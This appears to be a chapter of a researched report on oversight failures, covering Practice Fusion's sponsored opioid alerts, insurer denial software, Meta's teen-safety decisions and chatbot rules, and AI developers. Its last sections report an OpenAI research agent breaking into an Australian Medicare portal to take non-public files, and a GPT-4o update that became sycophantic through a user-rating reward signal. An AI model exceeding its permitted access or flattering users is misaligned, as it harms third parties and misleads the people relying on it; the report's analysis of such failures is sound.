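Practice Fusion could see how prescribing was changing because it held the records of all the doctors who used its software. In December 2016 it told the drugmaker that there was "a general shift" from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. Individual doctors couldn't see this shift, and the alert didn't include a brand name that might have made them suspicious. Jamie Weisman, a dermatologist near Atlanta who had used the software for five years, told the Los Angeles Times that she learned of the deal from the news and couldn't recall seeing a pain alert. She may never have received one,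 or it may have been too ordinary to remember.

The size of the alert's effect on prescribing is less clear. Practice Fusion admitted that providers who received the alert prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. But the US Department of Justice does not say how much higher, and the comparison was not an experiment. Doctors whose patients were in more pain would have received more alerts and probably prescribed more opioids anyway.

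At the December meeting, Practice Fusion also showed that only 39 percent of patients on extended-release opioids reported less pain, the lowest share for any of the drug types it compared. Those patients may have been in worse condition to begin with, but a company that cared mainly about treating pain would surely have wanted to find out whether that explained the result.

One person at the meeting, a lawyer for the drugmaker, noted that the alert had not received a proper legal review and considered pausing it. The alert kept running while Practice Fusion's director of national accounts collected documents for the review, and the documents he supplied did not explain the program's commercial purpose.

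Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, including more than $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture, according to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine in Vermont History*. The civil settlement also resolved allegations, which the company did not admit, about 13 other sponsored alerts. The company had not disclosed the opioid deal even after prosecutors formally requested documents about the drugmaker, according to its agreement with the department.

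The agreement required Practice Fusion to put its records of the scheme online, where the public can now read more than 400 documents. An independent organization also had to approve any future sponsored alert before doctors saw it. Review at this stage is sensible because the reviewer can ask who paid for the alert and compare its menu with medical guidelines, which a doctor with a patient waiting is unlikely to do.

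### A denial every second

Doctors who work for insurers decide, usually without meeting the patient, whether the company will pay for care that another doctor has recommended.

Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, faces a lawsuit over a claims system called PxDx. In *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026) summarizes the complaint as alleging that Cigna's doctors could use the system to deny claims in batches at about one a second. Potter is a prominent critic of the insurance industry, and Cigna is contesting the allegation in court.

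If the figure is right, the doctors had even less time than the opioid reviewer who took 45 seconds. Nobody can read a medical file in one second, so any medical judgment in the decision must have come from whoever wrote the system's rules. Some denials could still be correct. If a policy never covers a certain test for a certain condition, a doctor may have nothing to add after reading the file. But in that case the insurer is applying a rule, and it shouldn't use a doctor's signature to suggest that someone considered the patient.

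The case has not reached trial. Judge Dale Drozd's *Minute Order* (2026) gave the patients until October 15 to ask for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Cigna's response is due on December 23.

### What nH Predict does

The software's role is harder to determine in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth. The suit covers Medicare Advantage plans, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people. After leaving the hospital, some patients need weeks of nursing and physical therapy in a skilled nursing facility. nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how long a patient's stay will last by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database.

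UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning aid. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses its estimate to prepare for the patient's discharge, for example by arranging help at home. The estimate also helps the coordinator choose when to review whether the patient still needs the facility. At each review, the coordinator can approve more days or refer the case to a physician. Only a physician can deny coverage, using Medicare's criteria and "without relying on nH Predict". UnitedHealth has about 1,500 coordinators for these continuing stays and 122 physicians who handle cases that might end in denial.

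The patients allege that the software took the physicians' place. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter reports that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and that Lokken's family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken had the fractures and that it did not cover his care after the denial, but it rejects almost all of the other allegations about how it makes decisions.

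The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Even if a physician makes every denial, the software's estimate can influence when somebody first asks whether the patient should leave. According to Potter, internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the software's projected length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a single 20-day stay, 1 percent is less than five hours, so the target presumably applied to averages. Such a target would give a coordinator a reason to refer a patient to a physician on the predicted date instead of approving another week. Even a physician who judged each case honestly could then receive more cases, and receive them earlier, than if the coordinator had relied on clinical judgment alone.

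UnitedHealth's denial rate for care following a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019, according to a US Senate investigation cited in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The increase fits the patients' account but doesn't isolate the software's effect. UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's coordinators, physicians and procedures at the same time, and it says it does not use nH Predict for two of the main types of facility that provide such care.

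### The 90 percent figure

Potter explains that the 90 percent error rate that articles about the case often attribute to nH Predict comes from the complaint and is the share of challenged denials that patients won on appeal. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed.

If UnitedHealth issued 100,000 denials, these figures would mean that patients appealed 200 and won 180, and that nobody reviewed the other 99,800 again. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the true error rate among all denials could be far below 90 percent. It could also be high, because many sick and elderly people may not have the strength to appeal. A successful appeal may also rest on medical records that the first reviewer never received. The 90 percent figure is a good reason to investigate the denials, but it doesn't measure the software's accuracy.

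### What the UnitedHealth lawsuit has released

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the patients' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims continue. On those, the court will ask whether UnitedHealth kept its promise to members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide on their care. The patients could therefore win without proving that any particular denial was medically wrong.

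In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records going back to 2017 about how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it and whether anyone designed it to replace physicians' judgment. The order also covers the savings UnitedHealth expected when it bought naviHealth, and the pay, performance reviews and discipline of the coordinators and physicians. UnitedHealth may withhold the source code, the data and the medical guidelines the tool relies on.

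UnitedHealth also has an internal AI Review Board. The company argued that the board's records on nH Predict were irrelevant, but the court disagreed and ordered it to produce them and name the board's members. These records could be especially informative because the members were better placed than any coordinator or physician to ask how the tool affected denials overall.

By February, UnitedHealth Group had given the patients' lawyers nearly 55,000 pages. The judge later gave it more time to comply with the March order because records covering almost nine years were difficult to collect, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. Handing records to the other side does not make them public, and the two sides have filed a *Joint Motion to Continue Sealing* (2026) for some court papers. Outsiders can read the legal arguments, but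 very little of what naviHealth's staff wrote to one another beyond what reporters have obtained.

The patients also argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for insurance because they expected people to review their claims. In September the court let UnitedHealth add a defense that can block lawsuits over prices a company has filed with a regulator. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set December 31 as the deadline for requesting class certification and December 2027 as the earliest trial date. In September the judge invited both sides to propose later dates (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). Humana, another large insurer, faces a similar suit over the same tool.

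### Trusting the machine too much

The doctors at Cigna allegedly had no time to think, but automation bias can affect even people who have time, information and authority, because they assume the machine is probably right.

This assumption is often reasonable, which makes the bias hard to measure. A doctor working alone might misdiagnose 20 patients in 100, and a program 10. If the doctor accepts every answer from the program, the number of mistakes falls to 10. Patients are better off, but the doctor's review has caught nothing, and the program alone would have served them just as well. Researchers can reveal the bias by planting errors in the program's suggestions and checking whether people make more mistakes with a wrong suggestion than with none.

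Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people during a simulated fire. Every participant followed the robot, even though it had malfunctioned earlier and they needed no expertise to find a clearly marked safe route. But people who think a building is on fire have seconds to act, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a doctor at a desk would accept a wrong diagnosis.

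Attention also fades when people watch a machine that rarely fails. Htin gives the example of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021. The system controlling engine thrust malfunctioned, and the pilots did not check the engine instruments for several minutes. When the autopilot switched off, they could not regain control of the plane.

Pharmacists face a version of this problem with NarxCare, software that scores a patient's risk of misusing opioids. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* (Kabella, Apollonio and colleagues, 2025) reports that 52 of the 54 US programs for monitoring prescriptions have adopted it, although its formula is secret. A senior pharmacy director testified in a 2021 opioid case that pharmacists might make "knee-jerk" decisions from the score alone. The director was describing a worry rather than measured behavior, but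 a pharmacist who can't see how the software produced a score has little basis for disagreeing with it.

Purdue gave $3.1 million in January 2017 to connect NarxCare to doctors' record systems in Virginia. If Reuters was right about Practice Fusion's sponsor, Purdue was then paying for one tool that encouraged doctors to consider opioids like its own and another that prompted them to suspect patients of misuse. Kabella and colleagues argue that such scores help shift blame for misuse from manufacturers to individuals. A risk score may still protect some patients, whatever its funder wanted.

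Htin suggests several ways to reduce overtrust. A judge could write down their reasons before seeing a software risk score, so that the score doesn't anchor their opinion. Software could show when a case is unlike those it was trained on, and operators could practice on examples in which the software fails. The ideas are plausible, but Htin proposes them as legal standards and reports no trials of them.

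A truthful explanation of why an alert appeared can still leave out who helped design it. Practice Fusion could have told the doctor that its alert appeared because the patient had twice reported a pain score of four or more, and the doctor still would not have learned that marketing staff helped write the menu.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

An employer who finds that reviewers approve nearly everything could easily choose the wrong remedy, because several different problems produce the same approvals.

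| Problem | Example | How to detect it | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has no time | The alleged one-second denials at Cigna | Compare the time spent on a case with the time needed to read the file | More reviewers or fewer cases |
| The reviewer trusts the machine too much | People following a faulty robot | Plant wrong suggestions and count how many the reviewer accepts | An independent judgment before seeing the suggestion |
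| An interested party shaped what the reviewer sees | Practice Fusion's pain alert | Compare decisions made with and without the software across many reviewers | Independent review of the design and its funding |

More time would have done little to help Practice Fusion's doctors, who could already take as long as they liked over the menu. A warning about automation bias would not help a doctor who has one second per claim. If the allegations about nH Predict are true, a physician working with it might have enough time and a healthy distrust of software and still receive cases that a coordinator had referred early to meet a target.

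### When a second review helps

Insurance appeals are evidence that human review can correct decisions on a large scale. In 2023 Medicare Advantage insurers ruled on nearly 50 million requests to approve care in advance and refused 3.2 million, according to Potter. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 percent of the refusals and won more than 80 percent of those appeals. Insurers therefore had to approve roughly 300,000 requests they had first refused.

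These figures cover all refusals, whether or not software was involved, and they don't come from a controlled experiment. But an appeal has advantages that a first review may lack. Someone who wants the decision changed argues the case and can supply missing records, and the reviewer knows the first answer is disputed.

Nearly nine in ten refusals were never reviewed on appeal. To estimate how many of these were mistakes, an insurer could pick a few hundred at random and put them through the appeals process without waiting for patients to ask.

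## Meta: internal research on teenagers and the approval of chatbot rules

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, employed psychologists, public health researchers and data scientists to study how its products affect people. Lawsuits have made public much of what they found, what they proposed and how executives responded.

One researcher wrote to a colleague about Instagram, "oh my gosh yall IG is a drug," and added, "We're basically pushers". The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* (2026) quotes the chat from a federal case in California, in which school districts and state attorneys general accuse Meta and other companies of putting profits above children's mental health. The chat shows that the researcher was worried, but not whether the worry was justified. Records of particular studies and decisions are better evidence.

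Many of these records appear in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief of more than 200 pages by the school districts' lawyers. It quotes hundreds of internal documents and depositions, often only a few words at a time, and the lawyers chose the quotations to win their case. The dates, numbers and written recommendations deserve more trust than the commentary around them.

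### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Meta's researchers designed an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, to measure how Facebook and Instagram affect people's lives. They planned to ask a randomly chosen group to stop using both for a month while a comparison group continued as usual. Unhappy people may use social media more, and random assignment keeps that from being mistaken for an effect of the apps. Working with the survey firm Nielsen, the team would combine questionnaires with data from the apps and participants' phones. They considered the design "of much higher quality" than the published research.

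The team ran a pilot first. According to slides from September 2020, people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others. Meta then ended the project, on the grounds that "the existing media narrative around the company" had biased participants' answers.

Some people at Meta did not accept this. Nick Clegg, who ran Meta's global affairs, asked whether media coverage could explain the whole effect. Another employee wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". A third worried that if Meta kept bad results to itself and they leaked, it would look like the tobacco companies. The brief does not name the person who stopped the study.

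Legal Reader quotes a fuller explanation from Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson. He said the pilot was supposed to test whether the design could overcome expectation effects, and that it could not. "And that is the reason this study did not continue," he said.

This is a real problem because there is no placebo for quitting Facebook, and someone who has read that Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better without it. But Meta could have published the pilot with that warning or tried another design. If Stone is right, Project Mercury failed because its method was flawed. Meta suppressed the research only if it stopped the project because of what it showed, which the quoted documents make plausible but don't prove.

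The pilot is also weaker evidence about teenagers than the lawsuits might suggest. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that it concerned Facebook, and the quoted findings don't single out young people. In December 2020 the US Senate asked whether Facebook could determine if heavier use by teenage girls correlated with depression or anxiety. The company answered "No." The districts' lawyers call this a lie. The pilot alone doesn't make the answer a lie, because it measured something different. However, the one-word answer left out what Meta knew from a 2019 survey of 2,503 teenagers, in which one in five said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves.

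Meta published some research but sometimes left out part of the result. According to the brief, an internal study found that 55 percent of American Facebook users had "mild" problematic use and 3.1 percent had "severe" problematic use. The published version gave 3.1 percent as an upper bound for problematic use. That number was correct if it counted only severe cases, but readers had no way of knowing about the 55 percent with mild problematic use. Meta's researchers revised their survey in 2019 and estimated problematic use at 12.5 percent worldwide, but the company did not publish that figure.

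### Private accounts for teenagers

In August 2018 Guy Rosen, a senior Meta executive, warned Adam Mosseri, who was about to take over Instagram, that strangers could look up a girl and start messaging her. "That is where all the bad stuff happens," he wrote. Making an account private would make this harder, but Meta left teenagers to find the setting themselves.

In the fall of 2019 a researcher held hour-long interviews with Instagram users in Los Angeles. Almost all thought younger users should start with private accounts. The researcher recommended this for all teenagers, along with limits on who could tag them, mention them or add them to group messages. Meta asked its growth team, whose job was to increase the number of users, what the company would lose by making the change.

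| Date | What staff advised | What the growth team expected | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | Make all teenage accounts private | The change would "likely smash engagement" | Postponed the decision |
| Spring 2020 | Private accounts would protect more people from unwanted contact | A loss of 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year | Kept the existing settings |
| August 2020 | Policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams: "Launch Now" | 2.2 percent fewer teenagers using Instagram daily after five years | Did not launch |
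| 2021 | Staff revived the proposal | Continued concern about growth | Preselected the private option for new users under 16 |
| Late 2024 | Instagram Teen Accounts | Not recorded | Extended private settings to existing teenage users |

After the decision in spring 2020, leadership asked the well-being researchers to "give us a story that frames our decision that we've already made". Two of them wrote a note arguing that strict settings would stop new users from forming good connections with strangers. One of them privately asked whether safety wasn't the point of their team, and a colleague replied that the point was to prevent another critical magazine article. A month later, Meta promoted one of the two researchers who wrote the note.

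By August, five teams wanted to launch the safety measure and only the growth team objected. The reason for the refusal recorded in later internal documents was that "the growth impact was too high". Several departments had reviewed the proposal, understood it and agreed to it, but that wasn't enough to get it launched. The growth team in effect had a veto over a safety measure, a power that safety staff didn't have over products they thought unsafe.

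The growth team may have been right about the benefits. In 2021 an employee complained that the change had "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics", the company's measures of harmful activity. But Meta had already weakened the change by then. The new setting did not cover existing users or teenagers who had lied about their age, and in February 2022 half of all message requests to teenagers still came from adults.

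Meta had estimated that private accounts would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram messages. The districts' lawyers multiply this by 365 and say that a year's delay allowed 1.9 billion unwanted interactions between adults and minors. That figure is unreliable because it assumes that the daily number stayed constant and that every unwanted message came from an adult. But even a small fraction of it would be a serious harm to weigh against 2.2 percent of daily users.

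### Objections that reached the top

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the decision on Instagram's beauty filters. Some filters changed the shape of a user's face in ways that would otherwise need plastic surgery. Meta banned these temporarily in October 2019 and consulted 18 outside experts, most of whom recommended a permanent ban because of the risks to body image and mental health.

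In May 2020 Zuckerberg lifted the ban but told staff not to promote the filters in Instagram's gallery. An internal paper listed "competitiveness/growth" among the key considerations. One senior executive emailed him, "I don't think it's the right call given the risks", and mentioned a teenage daughter who had twice been in hospital, partly for body dysmorphia, obsessive distress about one's appearance. In the same email the executive wrote, "I respect your call on this and I'll support it". The executive had information, seniority and direct access to Zuckerberg, but could only advise him.

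Meta also tested hiding the number of "likes" on posts, and its researchers found that this reduced harmful comparison with others. The test version cut advertising revenue by 1 percent and time spent by 0.29 percent. In 2021 Meta offered hidden like counts as an optional setting instead, and only 0.72 percent of users turned it on.

### What lawyers did to the research

As at Philip Morris, lawyers at Meta became involved in research. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia found that they had told researchers to "remove", "block", "button up" and "limit" parts of their work. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* reports that she applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes the confidentiality of legal advice when a client uses it to further a crime or fraud. Meta disagreed and said "no research findings were deleted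 or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

A federal judge in California reached a different conclusion in January 2026, holding that the exception did not apply to certain documents about research on young users (Field (2026), in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). He also found that editing them was not an attempt to destroy evidence, though Meta had to hand over complete versions (Yuan (2026), in *Meta didn’t engage in evidence destruction in social media case*). In July the D.C. Court of Appeals refused to overturn Williams's ruling because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). That test is demanding, so the refusal doesn't mean the appeal judges agreed with her.

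Business groups had asked the court to intervene. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* cites an article for company lawyers called "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell". Such advice is the modern counterpart of the tobacco industry's seminars on cautious writing. A lawyer can have a good reason to ask a researcher to remove a claim that the data don't support, but the edit can also keep a warning from the people who need it. MLex (2026) reports that in August 2026 jurors saw a 2023 chat in which Instagram employees complained that lawyers were redacting critical teen safety information before it reached Mosseri, the head of Instagram.

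More documents came out in October 2026. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* describes Meta rebuffing internal efforts to study teenage health and reports a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who blames social media for declining mental health. Slashdot's *Meta Discussed 'Whisper Strategy' to Discredit Social Media Critic Jonathan Haidt, Files Show* (2026) quotes the Guardian's finding that staff had discussed a "whisper strategy" against him.

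These notes show what staff wanted, but not whether they achieved it. In *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*, boyd (2026) writes that many scholars who disagree with Haidt knew nothing of the plan. In *Meta Executives Met to ‘Get the Academic Community to Disavow’ Jonathan Haidt*, Heer (2026) reports that one executive hoped for a critical article from "Gellman", presumably the statistician Andrew Gelman, who says Meta never contacted him about Haidt. The plan has harmed these critics anyway, since people now suspect them of working for Meta.

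### Rules that several departments approved

Meta's chatbots answer too quickly for anyone to approve each reply, so people have to decide what is acceptable when they write the rules. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what the chatbots were allowed to say. Its examples allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

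Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Stone said the passages were erroneous and contradicted the company's policies, and acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Later that month Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) says the company has designed its AI products to respond safely to teenagers' questions about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and has announced controls that let parents see how their children use these products.

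Such a passage could have survived review in at least two ways. The reviewers may have overlooked it. In a document that long, a lawyer might look for legal risk and an engineer for rules that software can follow, each assuming that someone else was thinking about children. Or they may have read it and found it acceptable. Stone's word "erroneous" suggests an oversight, but the separate limit for children under 13 suggests that whoever wrote the rules had thought about age. No public record shows which reviewers read the passage or what they said about it.

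The right fix depends on whether the reviewers noticed what the chatbot rules allowed. If nobody noticed, Meta could make one named person responsible for every rule about minors. That would achieve little if the reviewers had noticed and agreed with the rules. In the dispute over private accounts, several departments recognized a danger and lost the argument, whereas here they all approved the rules. A reporter's questions then led to the correction that the approval process had failed to make.

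### Meta's defense and the outside science

Meta says that the plaintiffs' lawyers rely on "cherry-picked quotes" and that it has put teenagers' safety ahead of growth for over a decade. It lists suicide prevention tools, limits on messages from adults, parental controls and Teen Accounts, and says some of these may reduce its profits.

The complaint about quotations is fair for stray chats but less convincing for the private accounts decision, where the record includes a formal recommendation, a forecast and later explanations that agree with one another. Meta now cites private accounts as a case where it gave up growth for safety. It did eventually do so, after rejecting the change at least twice.

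A list of safety features is also weak evidence of protection if few people use them. According to MLex, the states presented documents at trial that they said showed Meta knew only a small share of teenagers had adopted its safety tools. Few people used the optional setting for hiding likes, either. ICI could likewise cite the emetic in its weedkiller as a safety feature, though its scientists had found little evidence that the emetic saved lives.

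Meta has a stronger case on the science. It cites a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine as showing that social media has no population-level impact on teenagers' mental health. The report concluded, more cautiously, that the published research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. This means the evidence was insufficient, not that it showed no effect. O'Connor (2026), in *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco*, reports that the October documents include a plan to work with the National Academies and "greatly shape the nature of the questions they will explore". O'Connor is a prominent critic of the industry's role in science, and the plan doesn't show that Meta influenced the report.

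Experiments with adults suggest a small average effect. In 2025, Hunt Allcott and colleagues released a study, run with Meta's cooperation and much larger than the pilot, in which people left Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. They reported being happier, less anxious and less depressed than people who left for only one week, but the difference was 0.06 standard deviations, or 6 percent of the typical spread between people, which is far too small to notice in any one person. A minority could still be seriously harmed when the average effect is this small, and the study didn't measure what happens to a 13-year-old over several years.

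National trends are also inconclusive. Meta cites a federal survey in which the share of Americans aged 12 to 17 with a major depressive episode fell from 21 percent in 2021 to 15 percent in 2024, while social media use held steady or rose. This is evidence against social media being the only important cause of teenage depression. But the pandemic also receded in those years, and nobody knows how the rate would have changed if teenagers had used social media less.

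It is easy to read too much into Meta's own surveys. Of the teenagers who had wanted to kill themselves, 6 percent said the feeling started on Instagram, but that isn't 6 percent of all teenagers, and people can be wrong about where a feeling came from. The surveys are more reliable on what teenagers experienced directly. In 2021, 13 percent of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the past week. The case for private accounts rested on contacts like these, so Meta didn't need to wait for scientists to agree about depression.

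### The trials so far

In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman, known as KGM, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. She won $6 million in total, Fortune (2026) reports. TikTok and Snap settled as jury selection began. Plaintiffs also took Meta to trial in New Mexico and Tennessee, where Arturo Béjar, a former employee, was a key witness. Meta later tried to block his testimony in another trial, saying he had destroyed records by using disappearing messages to talk to state lawyers, according to MLex's *Meta asks US judge to block Bejar testimony* (2026).

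That trial, in a case 29 states had brought in Oakland, began in August. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had refused to decide the case in Meta's favor without a trial. In *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* she noted that neither side had identified the actual statements behind the states' claims of deception, and ordered the states to do so. Jurors saw an internal document about regulation that included the line "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine."

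On August 26 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, which ended the trial before Zuckerberg could testify. The payment equals about a month of Meta's revenue, which was $201 billion in 2025 (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) gives a slightly lower maximum. Meta also agreed to a hard cap on children's daily use, no push notifications during weekday school hours, stronger age checks and limits on features such as like counts, which its researchers had recommended hiding years earlier.

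The settlement left the jury's questions undecided. Wider federal litigation over harm to minors was still going on in October, when the documents about Haidt came out. The plaintiffs were still seeking thousands more documents at that time.

### The incentive not to look

If a company's research finds a harm, a jury may later see that research, while a company that never studied the harm has no such document to hand over in discovery. Publicity about internal research could therefore lead companies to do less of it, even though the public would benefit from more.

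Some of Meta's staff worried about exposure. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked slides from Meta's research on teenagers, and the company responded by publishing annotated versions. One of the researchers said Meta was "basically trying to discredit the work". In 2023 a study following 4,000 American teenagers could start only after senior leaders had resolved a legal dispute over it. Someone on the project objected to its catchy acronym, MYST, because it would make the study sound more interesting if it leaked.

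But Meta continued its research. In 2022 it surveyed more than 1,000 mental health clinicians, and in 2023 it surveyed 30,000 adults and 30,000 teenagers across 12 countries. Project Mercury ended about a year before Haugen's leak, so the leak can't have caused the decision to end it, though the employee who mentioned tobacco was already thinking about leaks.

Finding out whether the publicity reduced research would require counting the studies that Meta's staff proposed and completed before and after 2021, and comparing Meta with similar companies that had no leak. Court records can't supply these counts, because lawyers ask for documents about harm, and a study that a researcher decided not to propose has no documents to request.

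A count of studies could also miss a change in what the studies cover. According to O'Connor, the October documents show researchers frustrated that lawyers were stopping work on teenage mental health. The researchers asked whether the legal department would approve a study that "only included questions about social support/positive outcomes". If Meta limited its studies to such questions, it could run as many as before and learn very little about harm.

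## AI developers: staff warnings, withheld findings and release decisions

Courts forced Meta to hand over its staff's internal messages. Outsiders have far fewer such messages from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. Most of the evidence about them comes from the companies themselves or from reviewers who worked with their permission, and very little of it has been tested at trial. A company that admits a mistake is probably telling the truth, but it chooses which mistakes to admit and how much to explain.

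### An update that felt slightly off

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the update had passed the company's checks.

During training, a model's answers receive scores, and the model learns to give answers like those that scored well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting sycophancy.

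Before release, the automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Experienced OpenAI staff also tried the model by hand, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some were concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. No test at that stage measured it. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process.

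OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update because the trial users had liked the model, and it later described this as "the wrong call". It did not name the people who made the decision or say how many testers had doubts.

The user trial was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then judged the trial partly by the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please people would be expected to do well. This is a common-cause failure, because the same signal helped to create the problem and to hide it. The testers' unease was valuable because it didn't come from users' ratings.

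But their warning was a feeling about tone, much vaguer than the one about paraquat from Heylings, who had a calculation and a recommended dose. If testers often feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, a company that stopped every time would rarely release anything. To judge whether OpenAI should have listened, we would need to know how often such feelings had been right before, and OpenAI gave no figures.

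OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. The release finished on a Friday, and by Sunday staff could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. ICI was far slower to act on the doubts about its emetic. One reason is surely that flattery is easy to see on a screen, and another is that OpenAI still had the old version ready to restore.

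OpenAI also promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and user trials look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and might let volunteers try some models early. The promise gives testers' judgment more weight than it had in April 2025, but still leaves the decision with the people who want to release the model. A record of launches that testers had delayed or stopped would show whether the promise made a difference.

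### What the lawsuits add

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of the original GPT-4o into about a week so that it could launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Other families and several US states have sued over ChatGPT.

OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update is evidence that the company once released a model despite its testers' doubts. But Raine died about two weeks before that update came out, so the account doesn't confirm these claims. It can't show that the same thing happened a year earlier, when GPT-4o first launched. To show that it did, the plaintiffs would need the testing schedule, the testers' reports and the messages in which managers discussed them.

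Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified in Elon Musk's suit against the company that he had written a 52-page memo for its independent directors before they fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. The memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever acknowledged that much of the material came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and that he had not checked some of it with the people involved.

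This testimony is good evidence of what a senior insider believed and told the board, but it isn't a finding that Altman lied. The memo is mostly about honesty and management rather than the dangers of a particular model. Musk's claims concern whether OpenAI's leaders broke promises to run it as a nonprofit, so even a ruling on them would provide little evidence of how the company treats safety warnings.

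OpenAI's directors did have the authority to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and they used it. He was back within five days, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. Formal authority to stop something is less useful when the people who use it can't withstand the reaction.

### The Medicare portal

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

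The Australian government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct who knew about it and when.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
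| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has a weakness | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach by looking back through "billions" of agent runs, which suggests that nobody was watching at the time or that whoever was watching missed it. A person presumably set up the work, but that did not stop the agent from attacking a government website. Nobody could approve each step of so many runs, so the company would have to restrict what agents can reach or use software that raises an alarm in time to act.

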